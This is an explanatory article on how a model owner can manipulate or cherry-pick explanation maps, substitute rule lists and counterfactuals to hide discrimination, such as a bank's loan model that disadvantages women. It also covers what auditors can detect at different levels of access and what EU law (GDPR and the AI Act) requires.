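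Random noise scores about √(d/D), which is about 0.1 for the digits that the group generated from a known 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024 dimensions. On these digits, the ordinary gradient averaged 0.31 and gradient times input averaged 0.40. A gradient that scores 0.31 has about nine tenths of its squared length along directions where the data don't vary, because 0.31 squared is roughly 0.1. Adversarial training raised the gradient's average to 0.68.

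In a user study, participants compared pairs of maps without being told what the maps were. When asked which was more structured, they chose the tangent part of a map over the normal part of the same map 580 times to 0. Between two different maps of the same image, they preferred the one with the larger tangent fraction 315 times to 143. On CIFAR-10, they judged 217 times to 36 that gradient times input (tangent fraction 0.43) highlighted the object better than the gradient (0.27).

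These answers concern how the maps look. Bordt and colleagues point out that a map of randomly chosen tangent directions also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the model. They therefore treat alignment with the tangent directions as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. In the shorter 2023 version, they narrowed their main claim from "structured and explanatory" maps to "perceptually-aligned" ones.

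They also proved that good accuracy alone does not produce alignment. They constructed a classification problem in which a network makes no test errors, but its gradient is tangent for almost half of the inputs and normal for almost all the others. A misleading gradient can therefore result from ordinary training, so finding one does not prove that anyone manipulated the model.

### Is the altered explanation false?

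The altered gradient is the true gradient of the altered model. In the loan example, reducing an applicant's recorded taxes by 0.001 while leaving the income unchanged raises the score by 1, enough to turn any woman's refusal into an approval. The map correctly describes that sensitivity, but no real applicant has such a tax record, and a woman who asks why the bank refused her would learn nothing from the map about the actual reason.

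Heo and colleagues tried to settle the matter by removing pixels from images in order of importance and recording how much the class score fell. When they followed the original map, the scores of the original and altered networks fell almost equally fast, which suggests that the altered network still relied on the same parts of the image. When they followed the altered map, the score fell less than when they removed pixels at random, so they called that map "wrong". However, an image with missing pixels is also unrealistic, and its score can fall for that reason alone.

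Another approach is to decide in advance which models must have the same explanation. Models are commonly required to receive the same map if they give the same output on every possible input, a requirement Sarpong and Commey list as implementation invariance. The bank's two models can receive different maps without breaking this rule, because their outputs differ on impossible applicants. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that models must receive identical explanations if they agree on the data. Its test case has the same structure as the loan example, with two inputs in a fixed ratio and a model containing an extra term that is always zero on the data. The gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a common version of SHAP all break the stricter rule.

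The bank's explanation is faulty by that standard, but the rule does not determine the correct one. The paper also requires that an input get no importance if the other inputs already determine the prediction. When two inputs are in a fixed ratio, each makes the other redundant, so strictly neither should get any importance, but projection divides it between them. This difference hardly matters for the bank, since both approaches would leave gender as the main reason.

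### Later work on realistic inputs

Several newer methods keep the calculation closer to real data. For images, integrated gradients follow a straight line that passes through unrealistic pictures. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the line with the shortest path along a manifold learned by an autoencoder. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses paths from a generative model but states that it does not prove these paths stay on the data manifold.

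The bank can still manipulate integrated gradients when the path is realistic. In the loan example, the straight line from zero to an applicant lies in the plane where taxes are 0.4 times income, but integrated gradients along it still give 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes, because the gradient at each point keeps its part perpendicular to the plane. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, come closer to the 2020 defence by choosing the baseline so that the finished map lies in the tangent directions. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) applies projection to a model's output instead of its input. When a network expresses an angle as a point on a circle, the method discards the part of the gradient that would move the point towards or away from the centre, since that movement leaves the angle unchanged.

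Sarpong and Commey point out that all methods that learn the manifold need an additional model, which someone also has to verify. *AXE*, the method in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), avoids this by checking a finished explanation against real cases. It tests whether the features that the explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's decision from its decisions on similar cases. For the bank's applicants, gender would predict every decision, while predictions from income and taxes would be right only about half the time. In the 2025 paper and its follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), the researchers recreated an attack that hides discrimination from LIME and SHAP. In the follow-up's tests, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the false ones.

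## What an auditor can learn from a supplied explanation

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether the bank's altered loan model discriminates against women. The bank supplies an explanation map for every decision, and each map assigns far more relevance to income and taxes than to gender. What the auditor can conclude depends on what else the bank provides.

### Four levels of access

An auditor who has only the explanations can look for oddities in them. In gradient times input, for example, the contributions of income and taxes almost cancel out. An auditor who knows that taxes are a fixed share of income can reasonably add the two, and gender then dominates. But the maps don't show this relationship, and a heatmap that shows the size of each score but not its sign hides the cancellation. Applicants who pool their results would learn more from the decisions than from the maps, since the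 bank accepted every man and refused every woman.

With query access, the auditor can submit any applicant, real or invented, and see the model's output. This is enough to test directly whether gender affects the output.

An auditor who has the model can also compute explanations independently, choosing the method and its settings. Unlike a neural network, the loan model has a formula simple enough to read. Replacing taxes with 0.4 times income in that formula gives back 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income.

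An auditor can use the training data to learn which features depend on each other, which tangent-space projection requires. The model's history can reveal intent. If an earlier version made the same decisions with very different explanations, the auditor has good reason to ask why. The training code may contain a term that rewards a chosen explanation, as the code of Anders and colleagues did.

### Switching gender

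The most direct test is to submit the same applicant twice, changing only gender. In the original model, the score before the sigmoid (the function that converts it into a probability) changes by 0.9 · 1 − 0.9 · (−1) = 1.8. The altered model's score changes by the same amount, because the term the bank added depends only on income and taxes, which stay fixed.

For a woman with an income of 0.5, the score rises from −0.85 to 0.95, and the probability of approval rises from about 30% to 72%. Women score between −0.9 and −0.8, so adding 1.8 turns every refusal into an approval. The test therefore works even if the bank reveals only its decisions.

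Changing only the applicant's gender works as a test because a man and a woman can have the same income and pay the same taxes, so both versions of the applicant are realistic. Changing income alone would be a bad test because taxes would no longer match it. If income rises by 0.01 and taxes rise by 0.004, both models' scores rise by 0.001.

The switch also works when the score is flat around each of the two gender values, because it compares the values themselves.

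### What the switch can miss

A model can discriminate without using gender as an input. If the bank replaced gender with part-time work, and more women than men worked part-time, switching an applicant's gender would not change the model's decision. The auditor would then have to compare outcomes between the groups. The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. For the loan model, the gap is 1, the largest possible value. A gap doesn't show what caused it, and part of it may have a legitimate reason.

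Other features, such as a form of address, may also depend on gender. Switching gender alone then creates an unrealistic applicant, so the auditor has to change the linked features together.

A further problem is that the bank may not use the model that the auditor tested. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much this matters when the auditor can check only B applicants from a fixed dataset. After the audit, the company may switch to any model that gives the same answers for those applicants. Let N be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them, and s the size of the larger group. The company can then always increase the demographic parity gap by at least

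(N − B)/s

Suppose the audited model accepts half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women, so its gap is 0. Accepting the 500 refused men and refusing the 500 accepted women would widen the gap, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 of these 1,000 people, the company can still produce a gap of 0.8. If the 200 people checked must instead include equal numbers of men and women and reproduce the model's gap exactly, only 100 of them are among these 1,000, and the company can produce a gap of 0.9.

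This is a worst case because it assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of answers. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the increases stayed below the theoretical values. Larger audits made the increases smaller but did not eliminate them. An auditor who keeps a copy of the audited model can also compare its answers with the bank's later decisions.

### Misleading explanations without tampering

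*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a bank may be able to mislead an auditor without altering its model. The paper combines computer science with philosophy and law. Sebastian Bordt also led the Tübingen study of tangent directions.

The argument distinguishes cooperative settings, where the people involved want the same thing from an explanation, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting, as is a company that builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A bank and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial one. The applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, while the bank wants a decision that nobody can contest, so it has no incentive to reveal how the model really works. In a long relationship,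 the bank would eventually lose the customer's trust by giving a false explanation, but that deterrent is missing when the refusal is their only exchange.

The next premise is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many explanations fit. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one person's income prediction and got markedly different results. In a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual, each describing a change that would have reversed the decision. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

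The provider can therefore pick a convenient explanation. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model, and the reference data that some methods compare a person with. The original loan model shows how much the reference data can matter. For a model of this kind, a common version of SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's average. Gender contributes −0.9 to a woman's score if the reference group is half men and half women, but 0 if the group contains only women. Both calculations are correct, but the second explains only why her score differs from other women's.

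The last premise is that an examiner must be able to query the model to check whether the explanations have anything to do with it. But an examiner with that access can test the decisions for discrimination directly, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that the supplied explanations are then "useless". They remain so even if the examiner also has the source code and training data. The examiner can then rule out faulty implementations, but still has no correct explanation to compare with and little basis for objecting to a model that performs well.

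The provider has more freedom in some cases than in others. For the original loan model, the gradient and gradient times input both rank gender as the most important feature, and the bank would need to choose an unusual reference group to hide this. A regulator could remove much of this freedom by specifying the explanation method and the reference data in advance, though the bank would still choose the model.

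### What explanations are still good for

Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging and scientific discovery. Explanations can also help auditors, because a direct test covers only what the auditor thought to check. An auditor who suspects gender discrimination can change the gender in the input. But nobody may think to test whether a tumour detector relies on a hospital's watermark until a heatmap highlights it. The auditor can then remove the watermark to test whether the detector relies on it.

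An explanation the auditor computes also differs from one the bank supplies. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that direct tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they want the examiner to design and run them. Computing a projected explanation fits this advice. The bank no longer chooses the method, and if the auditor has estimated the tangent directions well, the projection removes the effect of changes made away from real data. The explanation still won't show that part-time work stands in for gender.

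An auditor who runs the explanation method independently can still be misled. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's owner can also falsify feature visualisations, which are synthetic images meant to show what a part of a network responds to. The researchers, some of whom are from TU Berlin and the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD, propose defending against this by checking which real images activate that part most strongly.

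Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further than Bordt and colleagues. They call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model judges different groups by the same criteria, because observational data cannot settle this without assumptions about cause and effect. In support, they cite the 2020 Berlin paper by Anders and colleagues. Its theorem is about models that agree on real data, but they misdescribe it as a proof that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones.

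### Explaining a substitute model

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues described a form of fairwashing in which a company shows the auditor a simple rule list in place of the real model. They measured fidelity, the share of decisions on which the list agrees with the model, and unfairness, the demographic parity gap. The models were random forests, trained on one dataset to predict high incomes and on another to predict whether offenders would reoffend.

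| Dataset | Fidelity of the rule list | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

The second list disagrees with its model on a quarter of the cases, so an auditor who could query the model would soon notice. Explanations for individuals are easier to fake, because a list only has to fit one person and a group of similar people. The researchers found a rule list for each of 2,634 women in the Adult Income data whom the model had rejected. Each list gave the same answer as the model and had an unfairness of zero among people similar to the woman.

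Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the group experiments with more models and four measures of unfairness. Their substitutes were less than half as unfair as the original models, with fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on recidivism data and 90% on credit card defaults. The credit card result is less striking than it looks because the original models' unfairness on that data was at most 0.04.

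An auditor could not reliably expose a substitute by testing it on new people or waiting for the company to update its model. The substitutes' fidelity and unfairness were similar for people whose data the researchers had not used to build them. One substitute agreed with its original neural network on 95% of decisions and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that high fidelity is poor evidence of an honest explanation.

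They suggested that fidelity within subgroups might reveal more. This is plausible because a substitute can have a smaller gap than the model only if it accepts more women or fewer men, so its errors cannot all be random. *Washing The Unwashable* (2022) introduced a detector, FRAUD-Detect, that compares fidelity across subgroups. The differences were significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed substitutes than for honest ones, and the detector withstood an adversary who knew about it. However, honest substitutes also make errors, so some difference between groups is normal. The paper also proves that fairwashing is hard to avoid as long as the original model is unfair.

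The altered loan model makes the decisions itself, unlike a substitute, so its explanations have no fidelity gap for an auditor to find. The gender switch is therefore more useful than a fidelity check.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

A lender can also mislead by choosing among true statements. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells a rejected woman she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said that it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the explanation that changed only her sex.

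Hinns and colleagues defined an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the best available one by the provider's actual criterion. They then used census data, a random forest and DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals, to study what auditors with different levels of access could detect.

- With the full stated procedure, the auditor can rerun it. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual but secretly avoided sensitive features, the first ten cases exposed the mismatch. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the first ten cases showed nothing wrong, and only a check of 100 cases revealed eight violations.
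- With only part of the procedure, such as code without its random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), ordinary variation can hide the selection. In 25 of 100 paired runs, explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than unrestricted ones, so they looked better by a standard measure of quality.
- With the explanations alone, detection is nearly impossible. An exception is a provider who claims to use a simple model but supplies explanations too complex for any such model to produce.

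Even a successful rerun proves only that the explanation could have come from the stated procedure. The provider may have tried other seeds or criteria without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and industries agree on the procedure in advance, including how to choose the seeds.

An auditor who can query the model can check for gender more quickly with the switch test, which finds the withheld counterfactual directly. In the original loan model, a refused woman could get a loan without changing gender only by earning more than nine times the highest income in the data.

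### What EU law requires

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and expected the Court of Justice of the European Union to settle what the regulation requires. The Court has since ruled twice on credit scoring.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions by companies that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court held that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is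 not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and a company could cherry-pick which one to give.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them and are based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

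The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties attached to them. For systems such as credit scoring, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on those definitions, so the postponement could also delay its practical effect.

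None of these provisions requires anyone to verify an explanation before the applicant receives it. A false explanation would not describe the principles "actually applied", but someone has to discover that it is false. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand information and carry out audits. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and to the source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient.
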